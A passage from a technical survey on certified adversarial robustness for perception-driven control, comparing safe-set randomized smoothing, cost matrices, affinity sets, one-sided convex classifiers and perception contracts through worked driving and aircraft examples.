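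The rule concerns slipperiness, but the controller uses only each label's stiffness range. Yang and colleagues rank asphalt above cobblestone in friction, yet they give both the same range, 40,000 to 60,000 newtons per radian. They give sand a range of 30,000 to 45,000. The controller therefore acts identically on the asphalt and cobblestone labels, so the table could list asphalt as safe for cobblestone without any risk.

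In the five-position example, each entry follows from the vehicle's motion. Yang and colleagues instead define the safe sets directly, arguing that a car that wrongly assumes the road is slippery only drives more cautiously. The certificate proves only that the label stays in the set, so if the set includes an unsafe label by mistake, the car could still act on it.

### The radius for a safe set

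Suppose that the smoothed classifier returns the label a for a clean image. Let p_a be the probability of that label over noisy copies of the image, and let p_b be the probability of the most likely label outside S(a). Yang and colleagues show that the smoothed label stays in S(a) for every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

τ = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)).

This is the standard radius formula, except that it compares a with the runner-up among the unsafe labels instead of among all other labels.

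The proof is almost the same as for the standard radius. The gap between Φ⁻¹(p_a) and the corresponding value for any unsafe label shrinks at a rate of at most 2/σ, so no unsafe label can become more probable than a within the radius τ. Another safe label may do so, but the prediction is then still safe. The printed proof applies the Lipschitz bound to the probabilities of two different labels, although the bound holds only for one label at a time. This is probably a misprint and does not affect the result.

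The new radius is never smaller than the standard one, because the most likely unsafe label cannot be more likely than the most likely label of any kind. The two radii are equal if the overall runner-up is unsafe. Xin and colleagues later proved the same ordering for a radius of this form.

For a worked example, take a classifier with the labels sunny, rain and snow. On a rainy road, let it return rain with probability 0.48, snow with 0.44 and sunny with 0.08. Snow is safe here and sunny is not. The standard radius is

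(σ/2) (−0.050 + 0.151) ≈ 0.05σ,

because the classifier can barely tell rain from snow. The safe-set radius is

(σ/2) (−0.050 + 1.405) ≈ 0.68σ.

At σ = 0.5, the certified radius grows from 0.025 to 0.34 without retraining, because the certificate no longer rules out a confusion that the designer considers harmless.

The simple sampling procedure abstains on this image, so the designer needs the method that bounds the probabilities separately. Suppose 100,000 noisy copies give 48,000 votes for rain and 8,000 for sunny. If the designer allows a 0.1% chance of error, split equally between the two bounds, p_a is at least about 0.475 and p_b is at most about 0.083, so the radius falls only slightly, to 0.66σ. Xin and colleagues compute both this estimate and the simple one and keep the larger.

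### Merging the safe labels

A designer who doesn't mind whether the classifier returns rain or snow could combine them into one label. The merged label then has probability 0.92, and its only competitor is sunny at 0.08. The radius is

(σ/2) (1.405 + 1.405) ≈ 1.41σ,

twice the safe-set radius. However, this certificate belongs to a different smoothed classifier, which counts votes for rain and snow together.

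The two classifiers can disagree on the same image. A perturbation of size 1.2σ might raise the probability of sunny to 0.42 and leave rain and snow at 0.29 each. The merged classifier would then return "rain or snow", with a combined probability of 0.58, while the original smoothed classifier would return sunny. The radius of 1.41σ therefore does not protect a controller that acts on the original three labels.

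The safe-set formula is pessimistic for those three labels. At a perturbation of 0.68σ, it allows the probability of rain to fall to 0.23 and that of sunny to rise to 0.23. Snow must then have the remaining 0.54, so the smoothed label is snow, which is safe. With three labels, the most frequent one has a probability of at least one third, which sunny cannot reach before the perturbation reaches 0.97σ. This bound needs no change to the classifier.

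| Guarantee for the same image | Radius | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The label stays "rain" | 0.05σ | 0.025 |
| The label stays in the safe set, formula of Yang and colleagues | 0.68σ | 0.34 |
| The label stays in the safe set, using the one-third bound | 0.97σ | 0.49 |
| The merged label stays "rain or snow" | 1.41σ | 0.70 |

Merging labels also gives the controller less information. If rain and snow share a label, the car has to drive on every rainy road as if there might be snow. With the original labels, it has to keep to the snow speed only when the label is snow, so it can drive faster in rain whenever the classifier recognises rain.

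Merging labels fails if no single action suits both. A drone can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a controller that averages the two actions flies into it. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) describes this failure for smoothing methods that average a controller's outputs. It instead divides the outputs into clusters and smooths each cluster separately, so the two routes are not averaged together. Its guarantees cover the controller's output at each individual time step, although the drone in its benchmark replans after every step.

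Earlier certificates for sets of labels took the sets from the classifier's ranking. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) certified that the correct label stays among the k most likely labels. With k = 5, its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 62.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with the 49% that Cohen and colleagues had reported for the top label. This guarantee does not help a car that acts only on the top label, because the correct label could be second and a dangerous one first. To use the guarantee, the car would have to act on the most cautious of the k labels.

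*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) points out that requiring the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay unchanged is not weaker than requiring prediction invariance. If a classifier gives sunny a score of 10, rain 1.0 and snow 0.9, a tiny perturbation can swap rain and snow, which changes the top-two set but not the top label. The paper's relaxed requirement is that the top-k set stays unchanged for at least one k from 1 to K, so an unchanged top label always satisfies it. Such a set may still contain both sunny and snow, because it depends on which labels the classifier confuses rather than on which confusions the car can tolerate.

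### When the clean prediction is wrong

In the formula for τ, a is the label that the smoothed classifier gives to the clean image, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the road is covered in snow and the classifier labels the clean image sunny. The safe set for sunny contains every label, so there is no unsafe label to compare with, and the certificate has no upper limit even though this is the worst possible mistake.

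Yang and colleagues exclude this case from their whole-system theorem by assuming that the clean prediction selects a stiffness range containing the true value. Xin and colleagues set the radius to zero whenever the clean prediction is wrong. Both solutions require the true label, which a moving car does not have.

For this table, the clean prediction must be safe but need not be correct for a certificate to keep the label in the safe set. Suppose the true label is light rain and the clean prediction is heavy rain. The safe set for heavy rain contains heavy rain and snow, and both are also safe for light rain, so a certificate for the wrong label still protects the car. The same holds for every cautious mistake in the table because the safe sets are nested.

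Nesting is not guaranteed in other systems. In the five-position example without wind, "left" is safe at position 0, where "centre" is the correct label, but causes a crash at position 2, where "centre" is safe. If the classifier mislabels a clean image from position 2 as "centre", a certificate based on the safe labels at position 0 would wrongly allow "left".

### What the stability theorem covers

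Yang and colleagues link the certificate to the controller by proving that the car stays close to its ideal behaviour under any perturbation smaller than τ.

The controller's guarantee holds only if the true stiffness lies in the range the controller receives, and a safe label can select a range that excludes it. On a sunny road, the true stiffness is at least 80,000 newtons per radian, but the safe label "snow" selects a range of 20,000 to 40,000. This contradicts the proof's claim that the range for the perturbed label contains the true value.

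The same problem affects all six confusions that the weather table permits. The ranges for neighbouring labels, such as light rain and heavy rain, share only one value, and the ranges for non-neighbouring labels share none. Except at those shared values, the theorem applies to weather only if the label does not change, but the safe sets were meant to relax that requirement.

The theorem covers label changes between road surfaces somewhat better. A change from asphalt to cobblestone leaves the range the same, so the theorem covers it fully. A change from asphalt to sand keeps the true stiffness in range only if that stiffness is between 40,000 and 45,000. The theorem would also cover a change from cobblestone to asphalt, although the safe set forbids it.

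For the remaining confusions, safety depends on the claim that assuming too little friction only slows the car. The car's equations of motion give this some support. They treat the front and rear stiffness as equal, so the tyres damp sideways speed at a rate of 4C/(mV), where C is the stiffness, m the car's mass and V its speed. This rate is higher when the road has more grip than the controller assumes and when the car drives more slowly.

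The claim is incomplete because a controller that underestimates the stiffness also steers too hard. If it uses 30,000, the middle of the snow range, and the true value is 100,000, the car responds 3.3 times as strongly as expected. The adaptive part of the controller estimates this ratio but limits the estimate to a set based on the assumed range. For snow, the ratio would lie between 0.67 and 1.33, so the estimate could not reach 3.3.

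An unexpectedly strong response acts much like a higher control gain. Yang and colleagues note that a higher gain in the adaptive controller reduces the time delay the system can tolerate. A designer could show that the lower speed and stronger damping compensate for this reduction by simulating the controller with the wrong range or by proving a theorem that allows for such an error.

Another way to close the gap is to give the controller a wider stiffness range. When the label is snow and the true label could be anything, the controller could use 20,000 to 120,000 instead of 20,000 to 40,000, and the theorem would then apply. But the controller's limit on tracking error becomes stricter as the uncertainty grows, so the car might have to drive very slowly whenever the label is snow, even if the label is correct. For numerical predictions, the paper's other method builds the range to contain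 the true stiffness.

### When a cautious error is dangerous

The safe set for sunny permits every label because the model's state consists only of the car's position and direction relative to the lane and how fast these change. There are no other vehicles, so slowing down cannot cause a collision in this model.

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second on a dry motorway and a perturbation changes its weather label from sunny to snow. The controller brakes to 15 metres per second. A driver behind brakes equally hard but starts 1.5 seconds later, so the gap between the cars shrinks by 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 metres. If the gap was 20 metres, the cars collide. If the controller had braked only to 25 metres per second, the gap would have shrunk by 7.5 metres.

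The safe set for sunny might therefore contain light rain but not snow when traffic is close behind, and every label when the road is empty. A fixed table has to use the smaller set unless the car can observe the traffic. Even then, the designer needs to check each label against each traffic situation.

The controller can also make the larger set safe again by reducing speed gradually after a change of label, which gives the driver behind time to react. But a car that really has driven onto snow then takes longer to reach a safe speed. The safe set depends on this braking policy as much as on the classifier, so an engineer who changes the policy has to revise the table.

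Yang and colleagues treat needless slowing as a loss of efficiency. They distinguish a stability attack, which makes the car assume too much friction, from an efficiency attack, which makes it assume too little. They return to the stricter goal of keeping the prediction unchanged to defend against the efficiency attack. If sudden braking is dangerous, safety would also require this stricter guarantee.

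### What the car can check while driving

The formula for τ starts from the clean image, but a moving car has only the image it receives, so the designer has to reason backwards from the received image to the clean one.

Yang and colleagues do not develop this case, but its rule follows from their table and the same Lipschitz argument. For a predicted label k, let the reverse safe set T(k) contain every true label l for which k is in S(l). Acting on k is safe if the true label is in T(k).

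| Predicted label | Reverse safe set | True labels to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | snow, heavy rain, light rain, sunny | none |
| Heavy rain | heavy rain, light rain, sunny | snow |
| Light rain | light rain, sunny | heavy rain, snow |
| Sunny | sunny | light rain, heavy rain, snow |

Let p_k be the probability of the predicted label over noisy copies of the received image, and let p_m be that of the most likely label outside T(k). If the perturbation is smaller than

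(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_k) − Φ⁻¹(p_m)),

the smoothed label of the clean image must be in T(k). If that label is also correct, the car can act safely on k. As with any certificate at run time, a bound on the size of the perturbation has to come from outside the classifier.

A snow prediction needs no certificate because acting on it is safe whatever the true label is, but a sunny prediction needs full invariance because acting on it is unsafe if the true label is anything else. Applying the original formula to the received image reverses these requirements, setting no limit on the perturbation for sunny and requiring full invariance for snow. A designer who confuses the two directions would therefore accept every sunny label without a check, including one an attacker produced from an image of snow.

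The car can sometimes keep driving when the certificate for a label fails. Suppose the received image has probabilities of 0.48 for sunny, 0.44 for rain and 0.08 for snow, σ is 0.5, and no perturbation exceeds 0.3. The certificate for sunny fails because its radius is only 0.025. But the smoothed label of the clean image could be snow only if the perturbation were at least 0.34. The clean label is therefore sunny or rain, and the car can safely act as if it were rain, driving more slowly than on a dry road but faster than on snow.

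This fallback works because the weather table always has a more cautious label. The windy five-position vehicle has no such label. If it cannot tell whether it is at position −2 or position 2, no step is safe, because it must move right from −2 and left from 2. The car has the same problem in close traffic if it cannot tell a dry road from snow, because suddenly slowing to the snow speed is dangerous on a dry road and keeping its speed is dangerous on snow.

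*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) analyses a similar difficulty for a shield, a component that restricts a controller to actions it classifies as safe. The paper calls a state "stuck" if it is not itself unsafe but the shield permits no action there. The proof cannot bound safety from below if the controller can reach such a state, so the paper assumes that a shielded controller never reaches one from its starting state. A designer who uses reverse safe sets needs a similar assumption or an extra action that is safe under every true label the certificate does not rule out.

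### The driving experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of images. They took 4,000 images each of sunny weather, light rain and heavy rain from the Carla simulator. The Road Traversing Knowledge set (RTK) has 400 real images each of asphalt, cobblestone and sand, and RobotCar has 2,000 real images each of sun, rain and snow. Each image's predicted label gives a stiffness range, which the controller uses to compute a speed and its control settings.

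The main outcome is a measure of instability. The paper gives no formula or unit for it and states only that it reflects instability in the Lyapunov sense and that lower is better. Without an attack, the original classifier scores zero on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Attack on original classifier | Attack, smoothed, σ = 0.25 | Attack, smoothed, σ = 0.5 | Attack, smoothed, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
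| Carla | 200.00 | 6.36 | 12.50 | 25.00 |
| RTK | 37.50 | 18.99 | 22.50 | 29.30 |
| RobotCar | 61.50 | 23.29 | 6.82 | 19.13 |

Smoothing reduces instability in every case, by 97% on Carla, 89% on RobotCar and 49% on RTK at the best noise level. Smoothing does not bring it back to zero, and on Carla and RTK instability rises as the noise increases, even though more noise gives larger certified radii.

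Whether these results agree with the certificates depends on the size of the attack, which the paper gives as 255 without naming a norm or a pixel scale. If this is an ℓ2 size on the usual 0 to 255 scale, it equals 1.0 on the 0 to 1 scale normally used for certified radii. Jia and colleagues, for example, equate a radius of 0.5 with 127/255. The attack would then exceed the reported radii of about 0.6 at σ = 0.25, but fall within those of 1.06 or more at σ = 0.5 and about 2 at σ = 1.0.

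On this reading, the label should usually have stayed in the safe set at the two higher noise levels, yet instability remained between 6.82 and 29.30. This may be because the smoothed classifier mislabelled clean images, which is more likely with more noise, but the paper doesn't report the classifier's results without an attack. The radii may also be averages, in which case some images had smaller ones. Some labels in the safe set may also destabilise the car, which the gap in the theorem would allow. If the attack was instead much larger than the radii, the experiment shows how well smoothing works in practice but doesn't test the guarantee.

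The paper also does not specify whether the attacker designed the perturbations against the smoothed classifier or the original one, and an attack on the original would be a weaker test. The datasets consist of recorded images, so a wrong label changes the computed speed but not the next image. The experiments therefore evaluate the controller's response to individual frames and do not run the full loop.

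The efficiency attack had a much smaller effect, according to the paper's tables. Speed fell from 29.42 to 27.36 on Carla, from 28.45 to 27.83 on RTK and from 28.46 to 25.35 on RobotCar, in units the paper does not state. With smoothing, it stayed at or above 29.41, 28.10 and 27.64, respectively. The paper's text, however, describes a fall on Carla from about 28 to 13. The attack therefore reduced speed on Carla by either 7% or more than half, and only the larger reduction would make sudden braking a serious concern.

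### How much the safe sets enlarged the radius

The paper reports certified radii for keeping the label unchanged and for keeping it in the safe set. On Carla, the printed safe-set radii unexpectedly shrink slightly as the noise increases, and in three cases they are smaller than the radii for an unchanged label, which the formulas rule out. The numbers make sense if the paper swapped the rows and columns of its three-by-three block of safe-set radii.

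| Dataset | σ | Unchanged label | Safe set, as printed | Safe set, rows and columns exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Carla | 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.58 | 1.19 |
| Carla | 1.0 | 2.26 | 0.57 | 2.26 |
| RTK | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.19 | 0.58 |
| RTK | 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| RTK | 1.0 | 1.84 | 1.14 | 1.99 |
| RobotCar | 0.25 | 0.55 | 2.26 | 0.57 |
| RobotCar | 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.99 | 1.14 |
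| RobotCar | 1.0 | 1.92 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

After the exchange, every safe-set radius grows with the noise and is at least as large as the radius for an unchanged label. The printed value of 2.26 for RobotCar at σ = 0.25 is also implausible because it is about nine times σ, which no practical number of samples could certify. The conference version that Yang and colleagues deposited with the US National Science Foundation has the same numbers in the same layout, so the exchange remains a strong but unconfirmed inference.

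On the corrected reading, the safe sets enlarge the radius by at most about 8%, on RTK at σ = 1.0. On Carla, the radius is unchanged to two decimal places. Even the largest gain is small compared with the thirteenfold increase in the worked example.

Part of the reason is probably that the classifier is confident on most images. If it returns rain with probability 0.99, snow with 0.009 and sunny with 0.001, the standard radius is 2.35σ and the safe-set radius is 2.71σ, which is 15% larger. When almost all noisy copies receive the same label, a limited number of samples can also be too few to distinguish a rare safe label from an even rarer unsafe one.

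Every label is safe for sunny images, so their safe-set radius has no upper limit and a plain average over the dataset would be infinite. The paper reports finite averages without explaining how it handled these images. If it left them out or gave them their standard radius, the averages omit the gain on the images where safe sets help most.

Among the remaining frames, safe sets help most where two safe labels are nearly tied, as when rain changes to snow. Prediction invariance fails there for any classifier, but a safe-set certificate can still hold if the clean image counts as rain. Once the clean image counts as snow, the safe set contains only snow, and the certificate fails again near the boundary. The reverse safe set has the same asymmetry at run time, so the car can accept "snow" throughout the transition but "rain" only after ruling out snow.

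## Guarantees that weigh errors by cost or group classes together

Yang and colleagues chose their safe sets for a car. Other researchers have relaxed prediction invariance for classifiers that don't control anything, such as malware filters and programs that sort photographs of skin lesions. They also treat some mistakes as worse than others, but they judge a mistake by its label rather than by what a machine does next.

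### Cost matrices

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, describe the harm of each mistake with a cost matrix C. The entry C_jk is the cost when an attacker perturbs an input of class j so that the classifier labels it k, and it is zero if the designer doesn't mind that mistake. To certify an image, they compute a region that contains every set of scores a bounded perturbation could produce, and check that no costly label can score higher than the true one anywhere in it. In the worst case the computation grows with the square of the network's size, so it only suits small networks.

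Xin and colleagues use randomized smoothing instead, which works on much larger networks. Their groupwise radius has the same formula as the safe-set radius, with the costly labels treated as unsafe. The formula compares p_A, the probability of the most frequent label over noisy copies of the image, with the probability of the most likely costly label. The pairwise radius compares p_A with the probability of one particular costly label.

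Like the safe-set radius, the groupwise radius is never smaller than the standard radius if the classifier labels the clean image correctly. It equals the smallest of the pairwise radii, because the most likely costly label is the hardest to rule out.

A control designer can use the separate pairwise radii. Suppose an image of a snowy road has probabilities of 0.48 for snow, 0.44 for rain and 0.08 for sunny, σ is 0.5, and both wrong labels are costly. The groupwise radius is only 0.025, because snow and rain are nearly tied, but the pairwise radius for sunny is 0.34. If no perturbation exceeds 0.3, an attacker can make the car treat snow as rain but not as a dry road. The designer could then lower the speed for rain until that speed is also acceptable on snow.

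Xin and colleagues combine the pairwise radii into a robust cost. For each image, they add up the costs of all labels whose pairwise radius is no larger than the permitted perturbation, then average over the images. If rain costs 1 and sunny costs 10 in the example above, the image contributes 1 at a perturbation size of 0.3 and 11 at 0.4. An attacker can cause only one label per frame, so the worst-case cost at 0.4 is 10. Neither number includes what happens to the car over the following frames.

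### Estimating the radius

Xin and colleagues compute two estimates of the radius and keep the larger. One is the simple estimate, and the other uses separate bounds for the top label and the costly labels. The second estimate assigns half of α, the permitted chance of error, to the top label's probability, p_A, and divides the other half equally among the costly labels.

The separate bounds help most when few labels are costly. For a classifier trained on noisy images, the simple estimate was the larger of the two on 0.9% of images when one label was costly and on 22.1% when nine were. Xin and colleagues present their way of bounding the costly labels as new, although ordinary certificates can also use separate bounds. For example, Cullen and colleagues write the standard radius with one bound for the top label and another for the runner-up.

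The proof shows that each estimate exceeds the true radius with probability at most α, but it doesn't cover choosing the larger of the two. The larger estimate can be too high only if the simple method's lower bound on p_A is too high, which has probability at most α, or if an upper bound on a costly label is too low, which has probability at most α/2. The total chance of error is therefore at most 1.5α. A designer who needs to keep it to 0.1% can set α to two-thirds of that, about 0.067%.

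### What the certificate adds and what training adds

Xin and colleagues tested several training methods on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, with cats as the class to protect. The table gives the share of cat images certified against the costly errors for each method.

| Costly errors | Noise training | Noise training with extra weight on cats | Margin training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled as any other class | 22.3% | 50.6% | 54.8% |
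| Cat labelled bird, deer or dog | 33.6% | 64.3% | 80.4% |
| Cat labelled dog | 50.4% | 72.3% | 92.4% |

In the noise-training column, only the certificate changes, and ignoring harmless errors more than doubles the share of certified images. Relaxing the certificate seems to help more here than in Yang and colleagues' driving experiments. This is probably because the classifier's predictions are less confident; it labels only about 65% of all test images correctly.

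Xin and colleagues propose margin training, which estimates each image's radius during training and penalises radii that are positive but below a chosen threshold. It therefore concentrates on images that the classifier classifies correctly by too small a margin. The penalty is proportional to the cost of the error. Overall accuracy stayed at about 67%, slightly higher than with noise training.

The average does not show how much the errors shifted between classes. Compared with MACER, which enlarges the radius for all classes alike, margin training reduced the error on clean cat images from 40.1% to 11.1%. But the share of dogs labelled as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%, and the total error on dogs rose from 31.0% to 53.5%. Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable because their cost matrix gives errors on dogs a cost of zero. If the protected class were snow and the neglected one rain,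 the car would drive at its snow speed on many rainy roads. In close traffic, switching needlessly between the two speeds could also cause a collision. A designer should therefore assign an error zero cost only if it would be acceptable for that error to happen often, even without an attack.

Stronger protection eventually reduces overall accuracy. When Xin and colleagues increased the weight of the robustness penalties from 1 to 6, the certified share of cat images rose from 22% to 81%, while overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. On the full ImageNet set, margin training certified 84% of street-sign images, compared with 58% for noise training, but its accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 58.4%. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the older method of Zhang and Evans almost matched margin training, certifying 92.4% of cats against the label "dog" compared with 93.5%, but its accuracy was 61.2%,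 compared with 80.9% for margin training.

With two classes, a cost matrix cannot enlarge the radius because there is only one wrong label to rule out, so any gain must come from training. Xin and colleagues tested this case on photographs of skin lesions, setting the cost of labelling a malignant lesion benign at ten times that of the reverse error. Margin training raised the certified share from 11.8% to 34.4%, and the share of malignant lesions that the classifier found from 15.0% to 41.3%.

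### Groups of interchangeable labels

In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson relax invariance by grouping labels. Their relaxed top-K requirement is that a set of top labels stays unchanged. Affinity robustness also requires that set to lie within an affinity set, a group of labels the designer has approved.

The certificate comes from a Lipschitz bound on the scores. Suppose a classifier gives rain a score of 3.0, snow 2.8 and sunny 1.0, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most 1.41 per unit of perturbation. Snow could overtake rain at a perturbation of 0.2/1.41 = 0.14, but sunny can't overtake either of them before 1.8/1.41 = 1.28. At a perturbation size of 0.5, the classifier can't certify "rain", but it can certify the set of rain and snow. If no approved set passes this test, the classifier rejects the image.

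This check does not use the true label, so a car could run it on each frame. Leino and Fredrikson insist on this property and criticise the earlier top-k certificate of Jia and colleagues because evaluating it requires the true label.

The main experiment used EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten types of land use. Many images show more than one type, such as a road through farmland, but each has only one label. All results are for an ℓ2 radius of 0.141.

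| Guarantee | Correct and certified | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction invariance | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| Highway and river may join any class | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| The same, and the two crop classes may be grouped | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |

Part of the gain comes from the definition, which counts an image as correct if the true label is anywhere in the certified set. Training also contributes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network trained for relaxed top-5 robustness certified a single label on 5% of the images that the standard network had rejected. It still rejected 56% of all images, compared with 64% for the standard network.

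With fewer rejections, a controller would use its fallback less often, but this helps only if the groups suit its task. Leino and Fredrikson allowed highway and river to share a group because the network confuses them and small images of the two look alike. For a drone that used these labels to choose an emergency landing site, however, confusing a river with a highway could be the most dangerous mistake.

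### Safe regions for an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Leino and Fredrikson also applied affinity sets to a controller. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft to continue straight ahead or to turn left, hard left, right or hard right. Its inputs include the distance and direction of the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advisory, according to *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A perturbation is therefore an error in these measurements rather than a change to an image. The original system looks up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, according to *Reluplex* (2017). Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks to save memory.

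*DeepSafe* (2017) introduced safe regions for these networks. It clusters inputs that have the same correct advisory and tries to prove that the network gives no other advisory within each resulting region. On one network, it proved 18 regions safe against every wrong advisory and found changes of advisory in six others. Experts on the system judged these changes borderline and of little importance. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports 177 safe regions, 125 of them safe against every wrong advisory and 52 against only particular ones.

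A region is "targeted safe" if the advisory can change only to a neighbouring one, such as from "left" to "hard left". This corresponds to an affinity set for each pair of neighbouring advisories. Leino and Fredrikson trained a network with these sets and certified 74.9% of test inputs as correct at a radius of 0.01, with 19.5% rejected. Their check takes one evaluation of the network. The earlier method averaged 7.6 hours per region it could certify and failed to finish within 12 hours on 16% of regions.

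These results are not directly comparable, because the earlier method searched for the largest safe radius, while Leino and Fredrikson fixed theirs in advance. They did not have the original data, so they generated random inputs and labelled them with a public network. They set the radius to half the smallest distance between two sampled inputs with different advisories. A denser sample would have given a smaller distance, because different advisories meet at a boundary. The later paper *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) also uses ACAS Xu, to test a method that finds safe regions with a stated probability.

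Neighbouring advisories are not always interchangeable. "Left" and "continue straight ahead" are neighbours, but if another aircraft is directly ahead, giving the wrong one may lead to a collision. The requirements in *Reluplex* take more account of the situation. For example, the networks must not give a strong turning advisory when the aircraft will remain vertically separated for a long time. A fixed list of pairs can't represent how the right advisory depends on the encounter.

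### Protecting only one class

In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) certify robustness for only one of two classes, which they call the sensitive class. This guarantee is meant for cases like spam filtering, where a spammer wants spam labeled harmless but has no reason to disguise harmless email as spam.

Their classifier first applies a simple feature map φ to the input and then a convex function g, and it returns the sensitive class if g is positive. A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes, so its slope at one point limits how fast it can decrease in every direction. The radius is

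g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖),

where Lip(φ) is the Lipschitz constant of the feature map and the last factor is the size of the gradient. With g = 0.9, a Lipschitz constant of 1.41 and a gradient of size 1.5, the radius is 0.42. The tangent plane gives no upper limit on g, so the formula provides no certificate for the other class.

The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On small images of cats and dogs it took 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for Gaussian smoothing. A camera recording thirty frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, so only the convex network could certify every frame at these speeds. Its ℓ2 radii were comparable with those of other methods but not the largest.

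Convexity restricts what the network can learn. Without a feature map, the inputs classified as the unprotected class must form a convex set, so the network would have to label the average of any two "dry road" images "dry road" as well. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a convex network can fit the cat and dog training images perfectly, but the one they trained without a feature map classified only 73.4% of those images correctly.

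Changing a classifier's threshold can also make its predictions more robust for one class and less robust for the other. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes a smoothed classifier that flags an input as unsafe if enough of its noisy copies are flagged. If 90% of an unsafe input's noisy copies are flagged, the flag survives any perturbation within a radius of 1.28σ at a threshold of 50%, and 2.12σ at a threshold of 20%. For a safe input with 10% of its copies flagged, the same change reduces the radius from 1.28σ to 0.44σ. Pfrommer and colleagues note that, at the extreme, the classifier always returns the sensitive class, with an unlimited radius but no accuracy on the other class.

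The direction of the certificate matters, as it does with safe sets. A certificate for "slippery", computed on clean images before deployment, proves that an attacker cannot make those roads look dry. To check the images received while driving, the designer would have to make "dry" the sensitive class instead.

### The same three labels under each guarantee

The labels sunny, rain and snow illustrate the differences. Suppose it is harmless to treat a road as more slippery than it is, but dangerous to treat it as less slippery. The cost matrix gives a positive cost only to the dangerous errors. The affinity sets are {sunny} and {rain, snow}, and the one-sided classifier merges rain and snow into a sensitive class called "slippery".

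| Change of label | Effect | Invariance | Cost matrix | Affinity sets | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny to rain or snow | harmless | excluded | allowed | excluded | allowed |
| Rain to sunny | dangerous | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Rain to snow | harmless | excluded | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Snow to sunny | dangerous | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |
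| Snow to rain | dangerous | excluded | excluded | allowed | allowed |

Only the cost matrix matches the effects exactly, because it can assign different costs to changing rain to snow and changing snow to rain. An affinity set that permits one change also permits the other. If the controller acts on the top label, the designer can group two labels only if acting on each is safe when the other is true. No two of these labels meet that condition, so every label needs its own set and affinity robustness reduces to invariance.

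A controller that acts on the certified set can still use the symmetric group by driving the car at its snow speed whenever the set is {rain, snow}. This works on both sides of the rain-snow boundary, whereas a directional certificate fails as soon as the clean image is classified as snow. However, the car also drives more slowly on rainy roads that the classifier can't clearly distinguish from snowy ones.

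Two one-sided classifiers in sequence could also reproduce the cost matrix. The first would separate slippery roads from dry ones and protect "slippery", and the second would separate snow from rain and protect "snow". The prediction for an image of rain could then change to snow but not to sunny, and the prediction for an image of snow could not change to rain or sunny. Pfrommer and colleagues briefly discuss sequential classifiers for problems with more than two classes. This works here because the labels have a single order from least to most cautious, which the left and right positions in the five-position example lack.

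### Costs that do not depend on the state

All these methods take the costs or groups as given. Zhang and Evans say that their test images have no obvious cost matrices, so they design some by hand. Xin and colleagues mostly protect classes that an ordinary classifier often gets wrong. Leino and Fredrikson group classes by visual similarity, by a dataset's categories or, for ACAS Xu, by the order of the advisories.

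A fixed matrix also assigns each error the same cost in every state of the plant. In the five-position example with wind, "right" is the correct label at positions 1 and 2. Labelling an image "centre" is harmless at position 1 but can cause a crash at position 2, so the designer must give this error a high cost at both positions. The same applies on the left, so the matrix rules out eight combinations of position and wrong label, although only six can cause a crash.

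Certification could handle costs that change with the state. The noisy copies and their labels don't depend on the cost matrix, so a car could use one matrix in close traffic and another on an empty road without running the network again. However, a network trained for one matrix might give small radii under the other. The designer would also need to calculate the matrix entries for each state from the controller and the plant, and none of these methods provides a way to do that.

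## Deriving the requirement from the controller and the plant

A designer who has a model of the controller and the plant can calculate which prediction errors matter. For a given state, the model shows which action each possible prediction would cause and which state would follow. A prediction is acceptable if that next state is safe. This calculation leaves out the camera and the network, which are the hardest parts to model.

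### Perception contracts

Let x be the state of the system and e the environment, such as the light and the weather. The learned component returns a prediction h(x, e), the controller g turns it into an action, and the plant moves to the next state f(x, g(h(x, e))). The designer chooses an invariant set R of acceptable states, which the system never leaves if every prediction is correct. A perception contract M then assigns a set of allowed predictions, M(x), to each state in R. It must meet two conditions:

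- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment e in the permitted range, the prediction h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R and every prediction y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) lies in R.

If both conditions hold, a system that starts in R stays there. The first prediction is in M(x) by conformance, so the next state is in R by correctness, and the same argument applies to that state. A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder. Any component conforms if M(x) contains every prediction, and correctness holds automatically if M(x) contains only the correct one.

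For a given R, the largest correct contract allows every prediction y for which f(x, g(y)) lies in R. Any other correct contract allows a subset of these predictions. The table of safe labels for the five-position vehicle is an example of a largest correct contract.

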